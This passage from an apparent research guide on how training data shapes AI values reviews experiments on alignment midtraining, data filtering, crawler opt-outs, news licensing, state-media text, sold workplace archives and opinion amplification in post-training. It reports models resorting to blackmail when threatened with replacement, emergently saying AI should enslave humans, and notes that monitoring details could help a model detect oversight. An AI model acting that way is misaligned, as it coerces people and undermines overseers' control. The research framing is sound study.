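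This is only a partial reply, because the held-out questions came from the same generator, have the same two-option format and cover the same worries, such as deception and power-seeking. The model may have learned only a narrow rule, such as "in a dilemma about AI safety, the AI picks the cautious option". Results on topics further from the training documents fit this reading. The base models hardly differed on questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. They differed somewhat on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of that difference.

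Stories didn't work either. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special token. Both did much worse than the documents built around the test scenarios. The researchers attribute this to stories being mostly plot and scenery, with few direct statements about how an AI behaves. They add that the successful documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

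OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. One copy got 340 million tokens of good examples, another got the same amount of bad examples, and a third got neither. All three were then trained in reasoning, with no safety training. On the original questions, the copies came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On tests built from chats and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, the copies given good and bad examples showed no consistent difference. In the chat tests, both did at least as well as the copy given neither, and the copy given bad examples did best on one benchmark. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the subject of alignment more salient, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

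The two experiments differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. OpenAI added its documents late, used only part of the set and did not mix them with ordinary text. Together, the experiments support only the modest claim that about 1 percent of the training text can strongly change a model's choices in situations the text describes directly, and that the effect weakens as the situations become less similar. A licensed archive or a company's old messages contain few scenes of AI systems facing dilemmas, so they would have to influence a model through the ordinary human conduct they record. Neither experiment tested that kind of influence.

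### Deleting text and adding text

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text to the pretraining data reduced bad choices more than removing text did, although developers often talk about safety in training data as a matter of filtering. The blocklist removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents and lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 percent. Adding 1 percent of good examples, without removing any of the alarming material, lowered it to 9 percent. Doing both lowered the base model's rate to 4 percent, but after post-training, the rates for doing both and for only adding examples differed by about two percentage points.

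One reason is that a filter removes text that discusses a fault along with text that shows it. The team designed the blocklist to miss as little as possible, and it caught a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, where speakers called for a moral stance. A model trained without such arguments has no norm to imitate. On the questionnaire for dark personality traits, the filtered base model scored worse than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards random choice.

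Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a different filter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they removed the training signal from every document that a classifier rated as harmful, about 5.5 percent of the tokens. The model handled moral dilemmas no better than one trained on everything, and both models ranked learning and creativity above other values.

This makes a developer's filters as relevant as its sources to anyone looking for blind spots. A filter that drops forum threads about family violence because they are upsetting may also drop the replies that explain how to help a sister who won't leave. None of these experiments tested that case, but the mechanism would be the same. Filtering still has uses. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is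 being monitored.

### What later training leaves in place

The gap of 34 to 9 percent shows that a pretraining effect can outlast post-training. The effect also persisted when Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. But it did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful material in one area leads to harmful answers in others. All four main models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless sports recommendations.

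Minder and colleagues studied what persistence depends on. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In about 10 percent of the documents, they inserted short first-person comments in which an assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text. They trained one version of the model with the comments from the start and another with the same comments only in midtraining. They then trained both on 300,000 example conversations written in the voice of the comments.

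The dilemmas in the test were new to the models. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or stay quiet so that patients can keep getting the drug. The version with comments from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining version. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the midtraining version kept the same priorities as a model without comments. Midtraining was enough for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

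These gains depended on the post-training. When Minder and colleagues replaced the matching example conversations with the original answers from public datasets, the model with early comments lost its advantage on the dilemmas. A model can therefore learn a value in pretraining but not show it, because later training brought out a different character. The team found traces of such hidden learning when they removed every example conversation that cited a particular principle. The model with early comments still cited that principle, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while a model without the comments never did.

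Later training can also override a motive that did show up in the model's behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by maximising profit. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with more than 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which fairness and profit favoured the same ship. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, replaced by ones that chose profit over fairness, the rate fell to 13 percent.

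In ordinary chat, the two versions were hard to tell apart. Both could explain the charter, and they endorsed it about equally often. An auditor who only asked about principles would have missed the change.

The study also measured how often a model follows rules it has read about but never practised. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in midtraining but not in the fine-tuning examples. The model followed these two 53 percent of the time, against 19 percent for a version that had never read the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reading the charter raised the rate only from 26 to 37 percent. The improvement shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced midtraining documents that showed the two rules in action with documents that only described them. A model can therefore fail to act on a custom that its training corpus mentions often.

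*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) retested models with 120 billion parameters that another team had midtrained with or without documents about good principles. In the test, the model has a chance to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. Before post-training, the model with the documents never did so, and the one without them did in 19 percent of runs. After training on example answers, the rates were 31.5 percent with the documents and 37 percent without them, and after reinforcement learning they were 32.5 and 45 percent. With 400 runs per model, chance could explain the 5.5-point gap after training on example answers but is unlikely to explain the 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning. Some of the documents' benefit therefore survived, but both models ended up blackmailing much more often than either had before post-training.

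An effect may also appear only after further training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), mixing text about music into pretraining made almost no difference to how well a model predicted such text immediately after post-training on it. After further training on chemistry, however, the model with the early exposure had kept more of that ability. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models with similar refusal behavior after supervised fine-tuning can respond differently to the same further training, depending on the text used in the last stretch of pretraining. A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model should therefore repeat the value tests afterwards, even if two candidates looked identical before.

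The studies' results differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding good examples late, while Minder and colleagues had little effect on values unless they started early. The tests may explain the difference, since Tice's documents describe situations very close to the test questions, while Minder's dilemmas are further from the training text. Post-training may also explain it, since it matched the early text in one study but not the other. No published experiment has varied both factors.

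### Designing a test and paying for it

Suppose a developer wants to know how a landlords' trade magazine affects a model's advice on tenancy. The developer should train one copy of the model with the magazine and a control copy with the same number of tokens on the same subject from other sources, such as tenants' guides and court reports. Without that replacement text, the control copy would also see less text about housing, which could itself explain a difference in the advice. If the two copies still differ, the magazine's outlook is a much more likely cause than the subject itself. Minder and colleagues used a stricter control, matching exactly which tokens each version learned from.

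The share of the magazine in the mixture is easy to keep constant in a small trial, but the number of times the model reads it is not. For a training run of *T* tokens in which a source of *n* tokens has share *h*, the number of repetitions is

$$R=\frac{T\,h}{n}$$

If a magazine archive of 100 million tokens makes up 1 percent of a 500-billion-token training run, the model trains on it 50 times. In a 5-billion-token trial with the same share, the model trains on only half of it. Using a random hundredth of the archive in the trial, or 1 million tokens, restores the 50 repetitions. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) used trials a sixteenth of the full length to predict the best share of web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The prediction was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 without matched repetition, and by 0.10 with it. The paper measured how well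 models predict text, so the effect on values remains to be tested, but we can't assume it is smaller.

The developer should use two sets of questions. It can write one about matters the magazine covers, such as deposits and late rent, and ask people who have never read the magazine to write another about quarrels between neighbours or between a parent and an adult child. A shift on the first set alone means the model has picked up the magazine's views on renting. A shift on both would suggest something broader. Both copies of the model should answer the questions before and after post-training, and ideally after a second kind of post-training too, because Minder and colleagues show that an effect can be visible after one kind and hidden after another.

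A complete run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which costs roughly $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. Running two conditions three times each, enough to get some idea of how much results vary by chance, would cost about $210,000. That is a lot for a university group, though not for a large developer, and the resulting models would be far smaller than the ones people use.

Branching is cheaper because both copies start from the same partly trained model and differ only in the last stretch of training. Midtraining was about 9 percent of the text in the Tice experiment, so branching at the start of midtraining would cost around $3,000 per copy, plus post-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind with an intermediate version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which is far larger than most groups could train from scratch.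 Different selections from Olmo's own pretraining text steered the model towards either copying surface patterns or applying the underlying rule. However, a branch can't detect an effect that requires exposure early in training.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* introduces grafting, which takes even less compute. The developer trains a base model on the new text, then adds the resulting change in its parameters to a model that has already been through post-training, so post-training doesn't have to be repeated for every text. On the blackmail test, grafted models resorted to blackmail in about 1 percent of runs or fewer, while the model that had received the documents in the normal order did so in about a third. Grafting shows which way a text shifts a model's behavior, but it can badly overstate how much of the effect will remain in the finished product, because the added change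 doesn't go through the post-training that may weaken it.

A small trial that finds nothing is hard to interpret. When Minder and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, early comments beat late ones on the moral dilemmas by only about 4 points, compared with 19 at the larger size. Baines and colleagues found no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried. A developer who gets a null result at that size should repeat the test on a larger model before concluding that the magazine is harmless.

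## Checking what licensed and workplace text adds and leaves out

In the trial with the landlords' magazine, the developer decided what went into each copy's training text, but outside a trial, other people make many of those decisions. Some publishers sell their archives, others block crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), and many people have never written anything that a crawler could find or a company would buy. These differences change the balance of views in a corpus even when nobody edits the text.

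### How withdrawals shift the balance

Suppose a corpus contains 100 articles about rent control, 80 from city newspapers and 20 from landlords' associations. If the newspapers withdraw 60 percent of their articles and the associations withdraw 10 percent, 32 newspaper articles and 18 association articles remain. The associations' share rises from 20 to 36 percent, although they have written nothing new. If the developer buys back a quarter of the withdrawn newspaper articles, the corpus has 44 newspaper articles and the associations' share falls to 29 percent. To return that share to 20 percent, the developer would have to buy back 40 of the 48 withdrawn newspaper articles.

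If *a* and *b* are the two groups' article counts before the withdrawals, and *w* is the fraction that each group withdraws, the new ratio is

$$\frac{b'}{a'}=\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{1-w_B}{1-w_A}$$

Equal withdrawals don't change the balance, however much text is lost. The formula also treats all of A's articles as interchangeable. The 12 articles the developer buys may come from the largest newspaper, while the lost ones may have included a tenants' column in a small weekly. The formula would then show A's share as partly restored, even though the tenants' column was still missing.

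### Who turns crawlers away

Most sites that refuse crawlers do so with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that named crawlers should not visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three open training corpora. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the corpora's tokens came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5 to 7 percent, and among the largest sites it was 20 to 33 percent. For the news sites in that group, it rose from 3 to nearly 45 percent within a year. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect these refusals to contain less news and forum text, and more pages from online shops and from organisations describing themselves.

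Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites' rate had been 23 percent in September 2023.

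In May 2025, 48 percent of reputable news sites and 3 percent of misinformation sites refused the crawler of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. With these rates, the formula shows that the ratio of misinformation to reputable news rises by a factor of about 1.9. If misinformation had made up 10 percent of the news text, it would now make up 17 percent.

That estimate assumes that sites hold equal amounts of text, that crawlers obey robots.txt, and that no other copies exist. It probably overstates the change. Some servers block AI crawlers regardless of what their robots.txt file allows, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that misinformation sites blocked Anthropic's crawler this way about as often as reputable sites did (25.6 and 24.8 percent). Developers also train on old crawls, which still contain pages whose owners have since opted out.

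*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares websites' refusals to be crawled with the text a crawler collected. OpenAI's crawler was refused by 58 percent of politically neutral news outlets, 19.6 percent of left-leaning ones and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. In FineWeb, a cleaned English selection from Common Crawl, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31.0 percent in 2025.

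The two researchers do not infer that the refusals caused the rise, but the refusals would produce a rise of about the size observed. Roughly 7 percent of the partisan sites barred the crawler, against 18.5 percent of the others, and with those rates the formula predicts an increase from 27.7 to 30.4 percent. A single matching number is weak evidence, since partisan sites may also have published more. A developer who watched only quality scores would have noticed nothing wrong, because the share of FineWeb text that passed a test of educational quality rose over a similar period.

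Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested whether the missing text changes a model. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. On ten general benchmarks, the model without that text averaged 42.8 and the model with it averaged 42.5. Also removing text from 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference, with an average of 42.6. The model without the opted-out text was worse at resisting falsified facts, and a related experiment showed a gap in medical knowledge.

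This is partly because copies of the removed text remain on other sites. Even after the team removed the sites that had opted out, the share of documents containing a long passage that also appears on the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent. But the filtered corpus contained proportionally fewer news articles and more personal blogs, so a model trained on it could know the same facts and still pick up a blogger's way of judging people. Fan and colleagues tested what the models knew and did not check for this effect.

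Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites and found that software companies often opt writers out by default. These defaults, set by website platforms and hosting firms, produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other countries. A Czech shopkeeper's product advice may therefore be missing from a corpus because of a setting she has never seen. Lawenda also found that site lists taken from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block its crawler don't appear on them, so an auditor who relies on such a list will undercount opt-outs.

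### Who sells, and to whom

Licensing deals restore AI companies' access to some of the withdrawn text. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. One of them, OpenAI's deal with *The Wall Street Journal*'s owner, News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) lists 48 deals for news, ahead of music and audio with 16.

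Licensing favours large publishers. According to an interview published by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, which makes sense for a buyer who wants a lot of text from one negotiation. But if a country's largest newspaper is close to its government or its business owners, the licensed text about that country will reflect their interests. Licensing also leaves out village newsletters, which have no one to negotiate for them, and customs passed on by word of mouth, which have no owner who could sell them.

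Each licence also benefits a particular buyer, so which newspapers a model learns from depends partly on its developer's budget and lawsuits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI but licenses its work to Amazon, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the journalism magazine CJR.

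However, an auditor can't work out what a corpus contains from a list of deals. Many licences cover live access, in which the model looks up an article while answering and its parameters don't change. Anthropic's first news licence, with the Associated Press, lets Claude show live election results, according to 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026). Media and the Machine counted 2 deals for live access or attribution in 2023 and 18 in 2025. A publisher's refusal to be crawled can also mislead an auditor, because some publishers that Meta pays still block its crawler and send their articles from a server instead, according to the trade publication Digiday.

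Copyright also skews which text developers choose. Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argued that the law encourages developers to use text that is easy to get and legally safe, even when it is demonstrably biased. Her example, described in Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018), is the email archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed after a huge fraud. Researchers trained many early language tools on these emails, while other researchers used the same emails to study gender bias and power at work.

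Levendowski's remedy was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without a licence. Developers have since relied on it heavily, but the legal risk remains large, as Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026) shows. A rich developer can now pay to avoid choosing between legally risky text and biased text, while a poorer one is still limited to whatever is free. Levendowski foresaw this when she warned that the law favours companies that own data or can afford it.

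### What governments leave free

Governments rarely charge for material they want to promote. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *State media control influences large language models* that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while independent newspapers restrict access and sue. Their six studies examine how this free text affects language models, mainly in Chinese.

Researchers first collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had selected for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, for documents that shared five-word sequences with those articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24 percent for some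 topics. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocks those sites would miss most of the copied text.

To test the effect, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on different Chinese texts. One version trained on scripted news, one on unscripted articles from state-controlled media matched by topic and date, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages. Each version then went through the same kind of English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80 percent of the time.

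The other texts also made the model more favourable, but less so. Some of the shift therefore came from training on more Chinese text, and the comparison with matched news suggests that the scripting added to it. However, as in the earlier experiments with partisan news, the model was trained on the added text last and in concentrated form.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked the two answers about equally often.

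The team then compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the local language rather than English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Countries with little press freedom also differ in other ways, such as how openly people criticise officials online. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive on its own. The case rests on the agreement between the Llama experiment and the national comparisons.

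An auditor without access to the corpus can borrow one of their methods. The team took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text, gave models the first ten words and counted how often the models completed the rest. The commercial models in the original study completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing found much higher rates in newer models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), an open collection of 118 million state media articles, could supply phrases for other countries.

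Some developers filter such text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes screening Russian-language data by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views and leaves only one on the web. This reduces the slant, but it can't restore what people would have written if the law had allowed it. It may also remove ordinary Russians' accounts of their own lives along with the official line, leaving the model with less information about those lives.

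### The records of dead companies

Developers who want agents to do office work need examples of what colleagues write to each other, and news and web pages contain little of it. Some AI companies rule out training on business customers' chats, but a company that is closing down may be glad to sell its records.

SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, handled nearly 100 sales of company archives in a year, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which draws on reporting by Forbes. The archives can include source code, documents, emails and messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. Cielo24, a captioning company, sold 13 years of records for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to an extract from the Forbes article in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. The records included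 jokes on Slack and tickets from Jira, a system for tracking tasks and faults.

The people who sell workplace messages usually didn't write them. SimpleClosure says it removes information that identifies individuals. *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* (Landymore) reports a warning from the head of a rival data seller that poor anonymisation could expose people's activities to the buyer, or even in a model's answers.

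A developer could train a model directly on these messages, and it would learn to imitate them. But the reported demand is mainly for "RL gyms", simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks through reinforcement learning. For example, micro1 sells AI laboratories a mock holding company called Roots, where agents handle financial services and complicated calendars. In these gyms, the old emails and tickets fill the agent's inbox and files, and a reward signal scores what the agent does with them.

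The reward can therefore matter more than the archive. One practice task Gizmodo describes is planning a colleague's birthday celebration. Suppose the score depends only on the booking, the budget and whether everyone got an invitation. An agent that met all three criteria would get full marks even if it announced the birthday to 200 people and the archive contained messages showing that the colleague had kept it quiet for years.

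### What an office archive might teach

Nobody has published a test of what these archives do to a model's values, so what follows is conjecture. TechSpot, a technology news site, says the records are valuable because they show how teams coordinate and deal with ambiguity. A model might learn from them to ask who owns a task before starting it, or to warn a colleague early that a deadline will slip. An archive contains thousands of instances of these habits, which public text describes in general terms.

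A model might also learn bad habits from the same messages. Employees write more carefully to their boss than about their boss, and a model trained on both may learn to be frank about people only when they aren't reading. If employees routinely answer messages at eleven at night, the model may treat that as normal and draft a reminder at midnight. Customers appear mostly as support tickets to close, so a model trained on enough tickets may treat a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing, even though she may have given up.

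Workplace archives leave out much of office life. People settle delicate matters by phone or in a corridor, especially when they know the company keeps their messages. A record of a dispute may contain the formal complaint and the lawyer's reply but not the apology over coffee that ended it. A model trained on such records might recommend formal complaints too readily. Removing names can also hide relationships, such as whether the person asking for a favour was the other person's manager or sister.

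The sellers are also a narrow group, mostly startups whose staff do much of their work in writing. The nephew whose uncle owes him two months' wages works in a shop that has probably never used Slack. Adding a hundred startup archives to a corpus could make a model better at office work, but also even more likely to suggest that the nephew send his uncle a firm letter.

Landymore asks whether companies that went out of business are good examples to learn business from. They may be no worse than others, since a startup can fail because its investors lost interest or a larger rival copied its product. The last months of an archive are more suspect, because people who expect to lose their jobs may hide bad news or stop helping each other. A buyer who gets the whole archive gets those months too.

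### The nearest experiments

The closest controlled evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to bad behaviour more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Tice and colleagues saw a similar effect from bad advice.

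In one of Betley's controls, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, and the same kind of code did not cause the broader misbehaviour. The model seems to have learned from what an answer implied about the assistant's intentions as well as from the code itself. In an office archive, those implications often depend on nearby messages. "Tell the client it's fixed" looks like an instruction to lie unless the training text also includes the engineer's message from a minute earlier saying the repair worked. A broker who deletes half a thread to protect someone's privacy could make an honest exchange look dishonest.

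We can't tell from these experiments how much harm training on an archive would do. Betley's main training set consisted entirely of flawed answers, while most office messages are about meetings and invoices, and a developer would mix them with other text. The flawed answers also came from an assistant, the role the model plays in the test. An archive contains people's messages to each other, which may carry over less to the model's answers.

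Experiments with social media posts come closer to ordinary human text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, continued the pretraining of four models on posts from X, formerly Twitter. They compared short, popular posts with longer, less popular ones, keeping the amount of text equal. One model's score on a test of scientific reasoning fell from 74.9 to 57.2 percent as the share of short, popular posts rose from none to all. Scores for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy tended to rise, and further training on instructions repaired only part of the damage.

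Those personality scores come from questionnaires, which have the same problems as other surveys of models, and the posts were again added late in training and in concentrated form. Still, the choice between two kinds of posts from the same site made a measurable difference. Buyers therefore need more detail than whether a model learned from "social media" or "workplace data."

A developer could test the archives directly by training one copy of a model on records from failed companies and another on the same number of tokens from surviving companies of similar size and trade. A third copy could be trained on the failed companies' records with the last six months removed. The test questions should include some about admitting mistakes at work and some about family quarrels, to see whether any office habit has spread beyond work.

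### Questions to ask of a licensed source

The law requires some developers to disclose part of their training data, but a buyer or auditor usually has to ask for the details below. They apply to both a newspaper's archive and a defunct startup's emails.

- Who wrote the text, and who agreed to sell it? If these are different people, ask whether the writers could object, and whether those who did so have anything in common.
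- Who writes about the same subject but refused, or never got an offer? With a rough count of each group before and after, the formula above gives the change in their shares.
- Does the licence cover training, live access or both? For a publisher that blocks the developer's crawler, ask whether it delivers text in some other way.
- At what stage did the model train on the source, what share of the mixture was it, and how many times did the model read it?
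- What did the seller or broker remove? Names are the obvious answer, but lawyers may also have taken out every message about a dispute, and the personnel department's channel may be missing altogether.
- What did people deliberately keep out of writing? A former employee or a local reporter can often say within minutes.
- In a simulated workplace, what earns the reward? Look for anyone in the scenario whom the agent could hurt without lowering its score.
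- In each language that users will write in, how much of the remaining text repeats a government's wording?
- Did the developer compare the source with other text on the same subject, such as a different newspaper's archive?

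## Checking whose opinions the example answers and ratings carry

A newspaper's archive may make up 1 percent of a pretraining corpus. Post-training sets are much smaller than that corpus, but every item in them is about how an assistant should answer. A few thousand example answers or ratings can therefore determine whose views a model expresses, even if the developer collected them only to teach it to follow instructions.

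### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

Liu and colleagues tested this by controlling how many example answers came from each of two groups. They used OpinionQA questions that divide three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, which gave between 1,300 and 2,500 examples per pair. They then made eleven versions of each training set with the same questions, raising the share of answers from the first group from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

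Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, then went through five training paths. One path used only supervised fine-tuning on the example answers. The others added preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. In preference optimisation, every pair contained one answer from each group, and the mixture determined how often each group's answer was chosen. In reinforcement learning, the mixture determined how often each group's answer earned the reward. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture.

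To compare a model with its training data, the team subtracted the first group's share of the examples, *p*, from the agreement score, or did the reverse when that group was the minority:

$$\text{amplification}=\begin{cases}\text{agreement}-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{agreement} & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70 percent of the examples give the Democrats' answer and the trained model has an agreement score of 0.9. The amplification score is 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.2. An amplification score of zero means the model matches the mix of answers in the examples, which can still strongly favor one side.

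The table gives the scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10 and 90 percent. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Example answers, preference optimisation | 16.5 | −6.6 |
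| Example answers, reinforcement learning | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Example answers, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Example answers, reinforcement learning, preference optimisation | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, every path exaggerated the majority on average, and only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and groups understated it. On the questions left out of training, the models still moved towards the majority, but by less than the mixture would suggest. A slant in the examples can therefore spread, in a weaker form, to questions the examples don't cover.

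Diluting the opinions in the example answers with five times as many general exam questions didn't help much, and the models still exaggerated the majority. Scores on three standard tests of social bias didn't consistently follow the change in opinions, so an auditor who relied on those tests could miss it.

### Why the majority grows

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model roughly how often each answer follows a question, but Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's likeliest answer. If 70 percent of a question's rewordings are paired with the Democrats' answer, a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would assign that answer a probability of 0.7, but it would be recorded as the model's answer every time. A product set to give the likeliest answer would also give the Democrats' answer every time.

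The team repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification shrank on every path but did not disappear, so they concluded that picking the most likely answer did not cause it. This second measure can also exaggerate amplification. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans agree with a statement. A model that agrees with a probability of 0.7, the same as in its training mixture, is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, and it gets the maximum agreement score of 1. Some of the measured amplification may therefore come from treating two groups with similar opinions as opposites.

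Preference optimisation has a stronger tendency to exaggerate. If answer A beats answer B in a share *p* of the pairs, the training loss is lowest when their probabilities before and after this stage satisfy

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(A)}{P_{\text{after}}(B)}=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(A)}{P_{\text{before}}(B)}\cdot\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If 60 percent of the pairs favour A, the odds of A grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Training usually stops long before that point, but it still pushes the model toward it.

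Reinforcement learning also favours the majority, because a model gets more reward by always giving the answer that is rewarded 70 percent of the time than by varying its answers. Yet the training paths that ended in reinforcement learning exaggerated the majority view least. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the training signal fades as the model's sampled answers become more alike.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture in the training data, so the majority's answer remained the most common but was no longer exaggerated. The training examples for these models included a short argument for the assigned answer. The reason for the improvement is uncertain. A model that answers directly makes one comparison, which nearly always favours the majority's answer. A model that reasons first has to begin an argument,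 and small differences between questions may lead it to argue for either side. The team also found that reasoning made models almost certain of their answers before preference optimisation began, which may have left that stage little to strengthen.

It is doubtful that the models learned opinions at all, because the effect of the mixture mostly reversed when the team listed the answer options in reverse order. The models had apparently learned in part to pick certain option numbers. The experiment is good evidence of how a mixture of examples turns into a mixture of answers, but weaker evidence that 2,500 examples can give a model a political outlook.

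### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the preferences they had created in eleven Llama models, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of example answers could bring each model to an even balance, with a final mixture that was between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the new answers regardless of how it answered before.

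Balanced preference data left the models close to where they had started. This follows from the formula, which multiplies the odds by 1 when *p* is 0.5. If a model favours the Republican answer by 1,000 to 1, pairs that favour the Democratic answer 60 percent of the time would reduce the odds only to about 17 to 1. Reaching even odds would take about 67 percent.

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because a model learns nothing from the scores when all its sampled answers are the same. When training ended with preference optimisation followed by reinforcement learning, no final mixture could balance 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models or 8 of the Olmo models. A developer who buys politically balanced ratings to correct a slanted model may therefore change very little, so an auditor should ask which training method used the ratings.

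Models with similar scores can also differ in how firmly they hold a position. The team fine-tuned models that favoured the Democrats on 40 examples of Republican answers. Models that had favoured the Democrats since their first training stage switched on 28 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that had started out Republican switched on 83 percent. (Both figures are for three-stage paths.)

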